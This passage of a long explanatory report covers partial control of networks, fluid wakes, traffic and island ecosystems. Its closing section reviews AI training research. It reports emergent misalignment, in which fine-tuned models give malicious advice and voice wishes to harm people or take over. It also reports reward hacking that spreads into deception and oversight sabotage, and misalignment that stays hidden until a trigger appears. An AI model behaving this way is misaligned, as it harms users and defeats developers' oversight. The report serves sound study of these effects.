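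$$u^*(t)=\frac{h(T-t)\,d}{\int_0^T h(s)^2\,ds}.$$

**A** now affects the calculation only through one curve, *h*, and one number, *d*. She can measure the curve by turning up the pump by one unit and recording the bedroom's temperature, which rises by 0.79 degrees in half an hour and 1.26 in an hour. To find *d*, she only needs to know how the bedroom's temperature would change if she did nothing. She can then calculate exactly the smallest input she needs, without knowing how the heat reaches the bedroom or what else it warms.

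Engineers call this approach data-driven control. They can also fit a reduced model, a much smaller set of equations that gives nearly the same curve. For the bedroom, two numbers are enough: how fast a unit of output warms it and how fast it loses heat. Cowan and colleagues consider such simplification essential for designing controllers, and argue that engineers should simplify the behaviour of the whole network rather than each node separately.

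In a network of 1,000 nodes, **A** has up to a million entries. A controller with one input needs 1,000 response curves for total control, but only one to control a single target. So in a linear network, a controller who can experiment needs much less knowledge for partial control than for total control. If she must succeed on the first try, she has no response curve and may need the full model.

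Measured curves remain accurate only while the network keeps responding in the same way, and they don't cover parts that nobody recorded. A controller who measured only the bedroom would warm the study by 2.3 degrees without knowing it.

### Planning

*Functional target controllability of networks* reports that the fewest inputs needed to control a whole network can be found quickly, but that finding the fewest for a chosen set of targets is NP-hard. In the linear model, this is the only respect in which partial control is harder than total control. A planner who can't solve the partial problem can use inputs that control the whole network, though there may be more of them than the targets require. Approximate methods can often find a smaller set.

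A stricter control goal can also make it easier to choose the inputs. *Functional target controllability of networks* (Commault, van der Woude and Frasca) requires that the targets be able to follow any smooth path over time, not just reach a chosen value. A driver wants this sort of control over a car's speed and direction, and cares little about the hundreds of other variables in the vehicle. The stricter goal can be met, for nearly all link strengths, when each target has its own route from an input and no two routes share a node. A standard network-flow algorithm can quickly find the smallest suitable set of inputs.

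A planner who has chosen the inputs and knows every number in **A**, **B** and **C** can use the rank test to check whether those inputs control the targets. This is harder to check from a map of the links alone. In 2019, Commault and his co-authors knew of no complete test that used only such a map to determine whether the targets could be brought to chosen values.

Researchers have since found tests for some types of network. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023), in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems*, proved a test that applies if, for example, every target has a self-link. To pass, each target must be reachable from an input, and no group of targets may outnumber the nodes and inputs that act directly on that group. The rooms that lose heat pass because the pump acts on them and each room acts on itself through its self-link.

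In *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, Gates and Rocha (2016) found that maps of a network's connections can be unreliable guides to controlling it when used alone. In models whose nodes follow on-off rules, two widely used map-based methods sometimes overestimated the number of nodes that had to be controlled and sometimes underestimated it.

The general case was still open in 2025. In *Finding Conditions for Target Controllability under Christmas Trees*, Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi (2025) knew of a complete test only for networks in which every link works in both directions. They refuted a test that others had proposed for networks with one-way links. Their counterexample has five nodes, two of which receive influence only from the same third node. Starting from zero, those two always move in a fixed proportion, but the proposed test wrongly classed them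 as separately controllable. They also gave a complete test for a small class of networks, which they call elementary Christmas trees, in which loops hang from branches.

Planning can also be hard when a controller sees only part of a system. One such task is finding a fixed rule that stabilizes an unstable linear system by turning current measurements directly into inputs. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026) prove in *Complexity of Output Feedback Stabilization* that no fast algorithm can find such a rule in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The complexity of this task had been one of the best-known open problems in control theory. They report that ChatGPT 5.6 could produce a long proof in one attempt, which they then simplified with its help. A second preprint, *Static output-feedback stabilization is NP-hard* (2026), addresses the same problem. The difficulty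 comes from partial measurement, not from having a partial goal.

### Beyond linear networks and single nodes

The rank test works for averages as well as single nodes, but Klickstein and colleagues assume in their energy results that each target is one node, as do Montanari and colleagues in their map test. An average may take less energy to control than a single node, as it did in the house, because the controller doesn't have to separate parts that move together. A difference between two similar nodes may take far more. The exponential reduction in energy is therefore not guaranteed for every emergent property, even one that is a weighted sum.

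The assumption that effects are proportional to causes is a more serious limit. A heat pump in a linear model has no maximum output, but the extreme heating and cooling in the more demanding plans might be beyond any real pump. Linear models also leave out thresholds and competing attractors, which make cell reprogramming possible. Engineers often use linear models anyway, because most smooth systems respond almost proportionally to small changes. Someone with a whirlpool 3.1 cm wide could measure how its width responds to a slight change in flow and use the result to bring it to 3 cm, but could not use that measurement to predict the flow at which the whirlpool breaks up.

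## What happened when people tried to control whirlpools, traffic jams and ecosystems?

Engineers have tried for decades to control the vortices that form behind a round cylinder in a steady flow, a simpler version of meanderingmoose's whirlpool. They usually want to remove the vortices rather than set their width, because vortices increase drag and make structures vibrate. This is still a test of partial control, since an engineer who wants to calm the wake (the disturbed fluid behind the cylinder) doesn't care where each bit of water goes.

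### Vortices behind a cylinder

In a slow flow, two eddies sit side by side behind the cylinder and stay there. In a faster flow, eddies break away from the two sides in turn and drift downstream in two rows. Engineers call this vortex shedding. Whether it happens depends on the Reynolds number,

$$Re=\frac{UD}{\nu},$$

where *U* is the speed of the flow, *D* is the cylinder's diameter, and *ν* is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. For water *ν* is about 10<sup>−6</sup> m² per second, so a wire 1 mm thick in water moving at 10 cm per second has a Reynolds number of 100. A rock 10 cm wide in a stream moving at 50 cm per second has one of about 50,000.

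Shedding starts at a Reynolds number of about 49. Above this, a steady wake is still possible in principle but unstable, like a broom balanced on a fingertip. Any slight sideways motion grows until eddies break away, so a controller has to detect each motion while it is small and counteract it.

In laboratory experiments, Roussopoulos (1993) used feedback from a single sensor to keep the wake behind a cylinder steady up to a Reynolds number about 20% higher than was possible without control, or about 59 if shedding normally starts at 49. At higher Reynolds numbers, the sensor near the cylinder recorded less unsteadiness, but the wake as a whole was not stable, so someone watching only the sensor would have wrongly thought the control was working.

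Park, Ladd and Hendricks (1994) simulated a similar controller. Slots in the cylinder blew and sucked fluid with a strength equal to the velocity at one point downstream, multiplied by a constant. At a Reynolds number of 60, this stopped the shedding completely. At 80 and above, it stabilised the main mode (a pattern of motion that grows or fades as a unit), but a secondary mode then arose. Even when the method works, the constant has to lie within a range that shrinks as the Reynolds number rises.

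Illingworth, Naito and Fukagata (2011), in *Feedback control of vortex shedding*, replaced the constant with a controller based on an eight-variable model of the wake. They fitted the model to a simulation of how the velocity at the sensor responded to a brief pulse from the slots. Fitting such a model is difficult above 49, because the oscillations grow until they are no longer proportional to the input. They therefore fitted it at 45, where the wake is stable by itself, and used the resulting controller at 60. It damped oscillations much faster than the constant did. Once this controller had calmed the wake at 60, they could measure the wake's response there and design a better controller.

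By a Reynolds number of 100, one sensor was no longer adequate. The unstable part of the wake extends further downstream as the Reynolds number rises, so a sensor close to the cylinder gives up-to-date information but measures less of the instability. Placing the sensor further downstream captures more of it, but disturbances take longer to get there, so the information is out of date. This may be why the sensor in Roussopoulos's experiments could show calm flow when the rest of the wake wasn't calm. Illingworth and colleagues also tested a pair of sensors, one 1.75 diameters downstream and the other 4.75.

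### Controllers that learn by practice

More recent controllers use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a score, and gradually favours the actions that score well. Rabault, Kuchta and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Neural Networks trained through Deep Reinforcement Learning discover control strategies*, were the first to apply deep reinforcement learning to vortex shedding. They simulated a two-dimensional flow at a Reynolds number of 100, with one small jet on each side of the cylinder. One jet sucked in as much fluid as the other blew out, and both pointed across the flow, so they couldn't reduce drag simply by pushing the cylinder forwards.

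The network received the velocity at 151 points and set the jets. Its score at each moment was

$$r=-\langle C_D\rangle-0.2\,\big|\langle C_L\rangle\big|,$$

where *C<sub>D</sub>* measures drag, *C<sub>L</sub>* measures lift (the sideways force), and the angle brackets mean an average over one shedding cycle. After about 24 hours of training on one processor core, the network reduced the drag coefficient from 3.205 to 2.95. A simulation without any shedding gave 2.93, so the network removed

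$$\frac{3.205-2.95}{3.205-2.93}\approx 93\%$$

of the drag that shedding caused.

The network began with a fairly strong correction, with the jets peaking at about 2% of the flow that meets the cylinder. Once the wake had settled, they never exceeded about 0.6%. The shedding was weaker but still present, and it soon returned to full strength when the researchers switched the jets off. Holding the wake in this unstable state therefore took very little flow from the jets, but they had to keep running.

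Other groups have extended the method. In *Robust active flow control over a range of Reynolds numbers*, Tang, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained one network at Reynolds numbers of 100, 200, 300 and 400, and found that it also reduced drag at values between 60 and 400 that were not used in training. In *Active Flow Control for Three-Dimensional Cylinders Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Suárez, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues (2023) moved from two dimensions to three. In *Toward Fully Stabilized Flow Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jia and Xu eliminated vortex shedding in two-dimensional simulations.

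| Controller | Flow | Reynolds numbers | Drag reduction | Effect on the wake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabault and colleagues | 2D | 100 | 8% | weaker shedding |
| Tang and colleagues | 2D | 100 to 400 | 5.7% to 38.7% | smaller swings in drag and lift |
| Suárez and colleagues | 3D | 100 to 400 | 4.3% to 17.2% | weaker shedding |
| Jia and Xu | 2D | 100 to 400 | 8% to 34% | no shedding |

In one of Jia and Xu's early tests at a Reynolds number of 300, a network cut drag by 31%, but the lift kept swinging. With the jets in a better place, it cut drag by 28% and the flow was nearly steady. An engineer who compared only drag would have chosen the first setup, even though it controlled the wake less well.

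Rabault and colleagues had a more extreme version of this problem. When they left lift out of the score, the network reduced drag by up to about 18% by creating a large sideways force, which would be harmful in most practical uses. They called this "cheating". Jia and Xu saw something similar at a Reynolds number of 400, where one network ran the jets at their limits and cut drag sharply while lift rose to its maximum. As control theory would suggest, controlling drag alone was easier than controlling drag and lift together, but it had a serious side effect.

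### Did these controllers need a complete model?

All four learned controllers in the table trained in simulators that solve the equations of fluid motion. Rabault and colleagues' simulator computed about 42,600 unknowns at every time step. In this sense, training them required a complete model of the flow, even though no person solved it to work out what the jets should do. So these results don't refute meanderingmoose's claim that steering a whirlpool requires an extensive model.

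They do show that the model and the controller can be separate. Garnier, Viquerat and colleagues (2021), in *A Review on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Mechanics*, explain that most such methods are "model-free", meaning that the learner doesn't use the rules of its environment and learns only from the results of its actions. Rabault and colleagues never gave their network the equations. After training, it needed only the velocity readings, and they also obtained some control with 11 and even 5 measuring points. They suspected that the network builds some internal model of how the flow responds, but could not read it from the network's 300,000 or so connection weights.

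A learner only needs something to practise on, so a real flow could replace the simulator. *Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders* (2023) notes that other researchers have already used reinforcement learning to control flows in physical experiments. Roussopoulos's feedback didn't rely on a complete simulation either, though it worked only just above the point where shedding starts. The eight-variable model is also strong evidence that control doesn't generally require a complete model. It was derived from a full simulation, but using only the response at one sensor, which an experimenter could in principle measure.

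This evidence covers only gentle flows. The simulations in *Drag Reduction in Flows Past 2D and 3D Circular Cylinders* go up to a Reynolds number of 8,000. The flow around the rock in the stream has a Reynolds number of about 50,000, and the rock sits on an uneven bed under a moving surface. Nobody in these studies tried to give a vortex a chosen width.

### One car in a ring of traffic

Traffic can form waves even on a road without junctions or obstacles. A driver brakes slightly, the next one reacts late and brakes a little harder, and several cars back, someone has to stop. The wave travels backwards along the road while the cars move forwards through it. Sugiyama and colleagues showed this in 2008 by asking people to drive around a circular track.

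In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a track 260 metres around. They could automate the speed of one car, and people drove the rest. The researchers asked drivers to follow the car ahead and focus on closing any gap, so that nobody would smooth out the waves on purpose. These instructions probably also made waves more likely than they would be among more relaxed drivers.

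The automated car drove at a constant target speed when the gap ahead was long enough, slowed towards the speed of the car in front when the gap was shorter, and stopped when it was very short. If both cars were moving at the same speed, "long enough" meant more than 6 metres and "very short" meant less than 4.5. If the automated car was closing in at 3 metres per second, these distances rose to 15 and 7.5 metres. The automated car therefore reached the back of a wave more slowly than a human driver would and often didn't have to stop, so the drivers behind it didn't have to either.

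The researchers changed the target speed during the run. The table shows averages for all the cars.

| Who controlled the car | Variation in speed (standard deviation) | Fuel per 100 km | Hard braking per car per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver, with a wave | 3.31 m/s | 24.6 litres | 8.58 |
| Automation at 6.5 m/s | 1.69 m/s | 18.0 litres | 3.45 |
| Automation at 7.0 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 15.0 litres | 0.21 |
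| Automation at 7.5 m/s | 0.64 m/s | 14.1 litres | 0.12 |
| Automation at 8.0 m/s | 1.56 m/s | 17.7 litres | 2.50 |
| Automation at 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 m/s | 16.7 litres | 0.31 |
| Human driver again | 1.44 m/s | 17.4 litres | 2.95 |

At 7.5 metres per second, speed varied 80.8% less than during the wave, fuel use was 42.5% lower, and 14.1% more cars passed a given point each hour. When the automated car's target speed rose to 8 metres per second, which was faster than the traffic was moving, a wave formed again. Another formed after the human driver took over.

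In a second run, a trained driver did the same job without automation. An observer told him to hold an average of 14 and later 16 miles per hour unless safety required him to go slower, and the variation in speed fell by about half. In a third run, the automated car set a target speed from its own average over the previous 38 seconds, roughly one lap. This needed no observer, but it was less effective. A second wave formed before the car damped it, fuel use fell by 28%, and slightly fewer cars passed each hour.

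These percentages compare the best period under control with the period when the wave was present, and most periods lasted only a minute or two. In the third run, the controlled traffic was still a little rougher than it had been before the first wave appeared. But the main finding is hard to explain as chance, because in the first run the waves faded and returned as the researchers changed how one car drove.

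The controller used its own car's speed, the gap ahead, the speed of the car in front and one target speed, without a model of the other 20 drivers. The researchers chose its settings using a simulation fitted to human driving and some road tests, so they needed to know roughly how drivers follow one another, but not how each driver would behave.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

Traffic is harder to control on a motorway than on a ring, because drivers can change lanes. If an automated car leaves a large gap, another driver may move into it and set off a new wave. Stern and colleagues said that only experiments on roads with several lanes could fully measure the benefits of automated cars on motorways.

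A much larger trial later put 100 automated vehicles into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, according to *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023). On that stretch of road, 276 cameras on tall poles can follow every vehicle for 4.2 miles. The project behind the trial aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10% more energy-efficient.

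Hayat and colleagues report that, in one part of this trial, a single vehicle driving differently from the traffic around it in one of the four lanes reduced both the swings in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. The researchers used the cameras to measure this for the surrounding traffic as well as for the vehicle itself. This extends the ring result to a real road with lane changes.

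But smoother speeds around one vehicle are a much weaker result than a 10% energy saving across a motorway. On the ring, the researchers recorded every car's fuel use and could switch control on and off with the same drivers. On the motorway, nobody could replay the same traffic without the automated vehicles, so part of any difference between days might come from the weather or the number of cars. The researchers also couldn't record the fuel use of thousands of passing cars. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the project's energy results rely heavily on models that estimate energy use from how a vehicle moves. Researchers tested these models by running a Toyota RAV4 on rollers in a laboratory.

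The road still had many stop-and-go waves after the trial. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses recordings of them that the same cameras made on weekday mornings between May and July 2024. This is what we would expect from the ring experiment, where waves returned as soon as the controlled car stopped damping them.

The benefit of controlling traffic on this road seems to vary greatly from day to day. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) fitted a traffic model to each of eight congested days and estimated how much of the delay speed control could remove. The estimates ranged from 17% to 89%, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle over 5.6 km. The figure was 35% on one Monday and 86% on one Friday, and the days with the longest delays were not generally the days when control would help most. These results come from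 a model, not from actually controlling traffic.

### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

Macquarie Island lies between Tasmania and Antarctica. In the nineteenth century, sailors and seal hunters brought cats and rabbits there. The rabbits damaged the vegetation, and the cats ate rabbits and native seabirds. In 1978, the island's managers introduced the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, and the rabbit population fell sharply. The managers later killed all the cats to protect the birds, finishing by about 2000. The rabbits then multiplied again and stripped the vegetation from large areas.

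Dana Bergstrom and colleagues argued in 2009 that removing the cats had caused this, because cats had been holding down the rabbit population and the virus couldn't do so alone. John Dowding and colleagues replied that year that they had exaggerated the cats' role. Rabbits had been very abundant before 1978, even though the island had plenty of cats then, and Dowding's team thought weaker control by the virus explained much of the later increase.

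A simple equation shows why rabbit counts alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose the rabbit population *R* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=(b-v-c)\,R,$$

where *b* is the rate at which rabbits would multiply if neither cats nor the virus killed any, *v* is the rate at which the virus kills them, and *c* is the rate at which cats do. With invented values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 a year, the population stays constant. If the managers remove the cats, *c* falls to zero and the population grows to about 3.3 times its size in six years. If the cats stay but the virus becomes less effective, so that *v* falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the population grows by exactly the same amount. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need separate evidence about how many rabbits each cause was killing.

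If Bergstrom and colleagues are right, removing the cats had a severe side effect, and the managers should have dealt with the rabbits first or at the same time. If Dowding and colleagues are right, much of the damage might have happened even if the cats had stayed. On either account, the rabbit population depended on more than one cause, and removing the cats meant relying more on the virus to control the rabbits.

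The managers then set out to eradicate rabbits, rats and mice together. Bad weather stopped their first attempt in 2010. In 2011, helicopters spread poisoned bait across the island, and hunters with dogs searched for the remaining rabbits. The authorities declared the island free of all three species in 2014, and the vegetation has been recovering, but the bait also killed some seabirds. Removing the rabbits alone could have left more food for the rats and mice, just as removing the cats had left the rabbits with one fewer predator.

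### Why some attempts worked

Controllers did well when only a few modes could grow. Just above a Reynolds number of 49, a wake has one main unstable mode, so a single sensor and a single control signal can be enough to suppress it. Suárez and colleagues found that even a controller with many jets may need few independent signals. In one set of simulations, they placed ten pairs of jets along a three-dimensional cylinder and trained one shared network on local regions of the flow, because training it on every combination at once would have taken far too long. The network could have set each pair differently, but in most cases the jets worked in unison. Park and colleagues had difficulty when a second mode appeared, and a more turbulent flow would have many more.

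The measurements also had to reflect the state of the whole system. Jia and Xu tested this by training four versions of a controller at a Reynolds number of 200. The first three saw only the current readings from their sensors, and all left the wake unsteady. Adjusting the learning algorithm in the second version made training more stable, and the third used a stricter score that also penalised variation in drag and lift, but neither change calmed the wake. The flow became steady when the fourth version was also given readings from earlier moments, which can show which way a disturbance is moving. For the car on the ring, the average speed of the traffic served a similar purpose, because it summarised all the drivers in one number.

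When several parts of a system affected one another, acting on them together was safer than acting on one. Penalising both drag and lift stopped the networks from reducing one at the expense of the other, and on Macquarie Island the managers removed three pests in a single campaign after removing one had gone badly. The networks still ignored most of the fluid, and the island's managers didn't try to set the number of each plant and bird. Both interventions only had to cover the parts that would react strongly enough to undo the benefit, though these are easier to recognise afterwards than in advance.

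The successful controllers also aimed for states that the system could maintain with little or no help. A steady wake and an even flow of traffic need only small corrections once they exist, though the corrections can never stop. An island without rabbits needs no correction unless somebody brings rabbits back. Reprogrammed cells stayed in the states that experimenters moved them into. When Stern and colleagues set the target speed to 8 metres per second, which the traffic could not sustain, the same car with the same controller produced a wave.

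## How far does training determine what an AI model becomes?

Training an AI model is one way to control how it is created. Most current AI systems rely on a language model, a neural network that learns from text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word).

The developer makes four main choices. The architecture is the layout of the network, and the data are the texts it learns from. The objective is the quantity that training should reduce, which for a language model is usually the loss

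$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is token number *t* in a text of *T* tokens, *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the probability that the model gives it, and *θ* stands for the weights, the numbers that set how strongly the artificial neurons affect one another. The loss is high when the model gives low probabilities to the tokens that come next. The fourth choice, the reward, usually matters later, when the developer scores whole answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

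The developer does not choose the weights. They start at random values, and a program changes them in many small steps:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

The term ∇*L* gives how much a slight increase in each weight would raise the loss, and *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues chose a common type of network, 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They then trained the resulting models on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody wrote the 6.9 billion weights in each finished model. The model's abilities and its dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, follow from those weights.

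A developer who wants a model to have a particular disposition therefore has to work backward to find data, an objective and a reward that lead to it. This is easier if she can predict what a given choice will produce.

### Can developers foresee new abilities?

The loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers use larger networks and more data, so they can predict it fairly well. Particular abilities are harder to predict. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that were absent in small models but present in large ones, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the small models. They called these abilities emergent because they were unexpected, whereas this report has so far used the word for properties that arise from how parts interact.

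One of their examples, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), was a test of modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders). Small models seemed unable to do it, and accuracy began to rise suddenly once training used more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers, shown in the middle column below.

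| Weights in the model | Sums completely right | Digits right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 32% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 53% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 95% |

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that such jumps may come from how researchers score the answers. The last column illustrates this by assuming that every sum has four digits and that the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, so it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*<sup>4</sup>. The share of correct sums jumps from 8% to 80%, but the share of correct digits rises much more steadily, especially given that the third model is over 13 times the size of the second.

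*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly, and Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers doubt that Schaeffer's explanation covers every case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are, and that it is unclear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. It also describes a jump that had little to do with model size, in which models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A model can therefore be capable of something before anyone finds the prompt that brings it out.

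Schaeffer's argument helps explain many jumps, but it doesn't solve the forecasting problem. Someone who wants a model to do her accounts needs every digit of a sum to be right. To predict when a model will manage this, she has to know in advance which smoother quantity to track and how it translates into correct answers. This is easy for sums, where she can count correct digits, but it is much less clear what to count for an ability such as finding a flaw in a company's network.

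Before calling an ability emergent, Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence of macro variables inside the network that predict what it does without reference to individual weights. They think suddenness and surprise are not enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place, but that doesn't make its success emergent. Behaviour alone cannot provide evidence of such variables, because a language model absorbs so much structure from its training text. A whirlpool gets its form from simple parts that are all alike, whereas training adjusts every weight separately to fit what people have written.

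OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, may be an example of emergence. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. But another group described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues find only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to predict moves. They conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

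A language model's abilities are still emergent in the looser sense that applies to whirlpools. The stricter test matters more to someone trying to control the model, because a macro variable inside the network would give them something to measure and adjust. Without one, they have to find out by experiment what their training choices do.

### Bad code and bad character

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for help with Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their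 work in 2026.

The rate of malicious answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it isn't limited to code. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each question had a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Copies of GPT-4o that learned wrong answers in any of these subjects became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice included robbing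 a bank among its suggestions. Copies that learned the correct answers did not become misaligned, which shows that the cause was the wrong answers, not the subject or fine-tuning in general.

The models trained on 6,000 written answers might have picked up a malicious style from the text. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. The only training signal was a higher score for wrong answers, and misalignment still appeared in many of the subject areas they tried.

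The researchers explain this with what they call personas. Among about 2.1 million patterns of activity inside GPT-4o, they found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Some of the o3-mini models mentioned playing a "bad boy" in their written reasoning. On this account, training on bad advice about cars makes a model more likely to act like a type of character it already knows from its original training text. That character gives bad advice about everything, so the model may recommend bank robbery without having been taught to.

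If this is right, the model's state before fine-tuning should help predict the side effects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They could use the activity that a test question produced in a model before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's activity in similar ways on the training questions and the unrelated test questions.

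### Which models become misaligned?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 openly available models on insecure code. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences that didn't invite a harmful ending, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. One model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code had the speaker fetch a gun. Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

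The table shows how much lower the score was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. The two runs for each model differed only in their random seed, which determines the random parts of training.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
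| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only the first two open models did so in both runs. Larger models tended to show a bigger effect, and size explained about 45% of the variation. Chance also seems to matter, because three models showed a significant effect in only one run, even though the developer's choices were the same in both. The scores are somewhat uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first.

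The subject of the training data made a large difference too. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried it on. This may be less surprising than the result for code, because their test includes questions about human safety, which medical advice concerns. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 prompts outside their training subjects. After training on bad advice, the share of misaligned answers was 26.8% for medical advice, 34.5% for financial advice and 27.3% for sports advice.

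### Preventing the side effect

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during fine-tuning and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill after 8 of its 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early could preserve at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, it could preserve 75% and 87%.

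Early stopping is a form of feedback, so it works only for properties that the developer measures. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether models repeated common falsehoods. Models often showed this kind of untruthfulness without general misalignment, or misalignment without the untruthfulness, so a developer who measured only one could have missed the other. Early stopping also failed when the skill and the side effect were too closely related. After medical training, no model could both keep 90% of what it had learned and avoid misalignment on the study's test.

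OpenAI doesn't let customers save copies of GPT-4o during fine-tuning, so Schreiber and Goldstein reduced its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

Changing the training data can also reduce misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six models trained on equal amounts of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to suppress misalignment that insecure code had already caused.

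These results suggest that emergent misalignment is easy to cause and often easy to remove, at least judging by the tests. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the misalignment until a particular kind of context triggers it. A developer who tests the model only with ordinary questions would then wrongly think she had solved the problem.

### When a model learns to cheat

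Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad advice, but they can easily reward the wrong thing by mistake. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program pass its tests without working properly. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a model that learned reward hacking in the kind of training the company uses also became misaligned in other ways.

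*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) replicated this independently in a simple, publicly available training environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Reward hacking again increased misalignment. Making the environment harder to cheat reduced it, as did inoculation prompting, in which the developer requests the bad behaviour in the training prompts. The model may still learn to cheat, but it learns to do so when asked. Tice and colleagues see this as evidence that explaining the context of bad behaviour in training can keep it from spreading to other situations.

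Inoculation prompting also works when a model is fine-tuned on bad examples. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which it cut misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, though suitable prompts could bring much of the misaligned behaviour back.

*Shallow Beliefs* describes a failed attempt to protect models by an apparently similar method, training them on artificial documents meant to give them a belief with the same effect as the changed prompts. Tests suggested that the models had acquired the belief, but reward hacking still made them misaligned.

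Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found none when they studied it on real coding tasks, though the model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Because results vary between training set-ups, it is hard for developers to predict the effects of their own.

### Leaving knowledge out

Other experiments show that developers can sometimes choose a result in advance and get it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a warning list, about 8% of the original training text. In a milder version, a small neural network reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed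 for training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the filtered text. The models did no better than chance on questions without listed options, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models' ignorance lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the forbidden topics, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo other safeguards.

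Filtering works because the target is a body of facts, which a model can't easily work out if it has never read them. But a model can still be given those facts later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions, so a model with a search engine might find what its developers had removed. Another technique, applied after training, made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a helpful passage together. The researchers measured harmless knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

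The researchers then tested whether teaching the models false information about the same topics worked better than leaving them ignorant. It gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text that resembled biology helped them guess the answers.

### Adding good examples

A disposition is harder to filter out than a set of facts, because no single type of document contains it. Tice and colleagues tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what its training text says about AI. They trained four versions of the same model. One used ordinary text, and another used text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving badly in difficult situations for one version and behaving well for the other.
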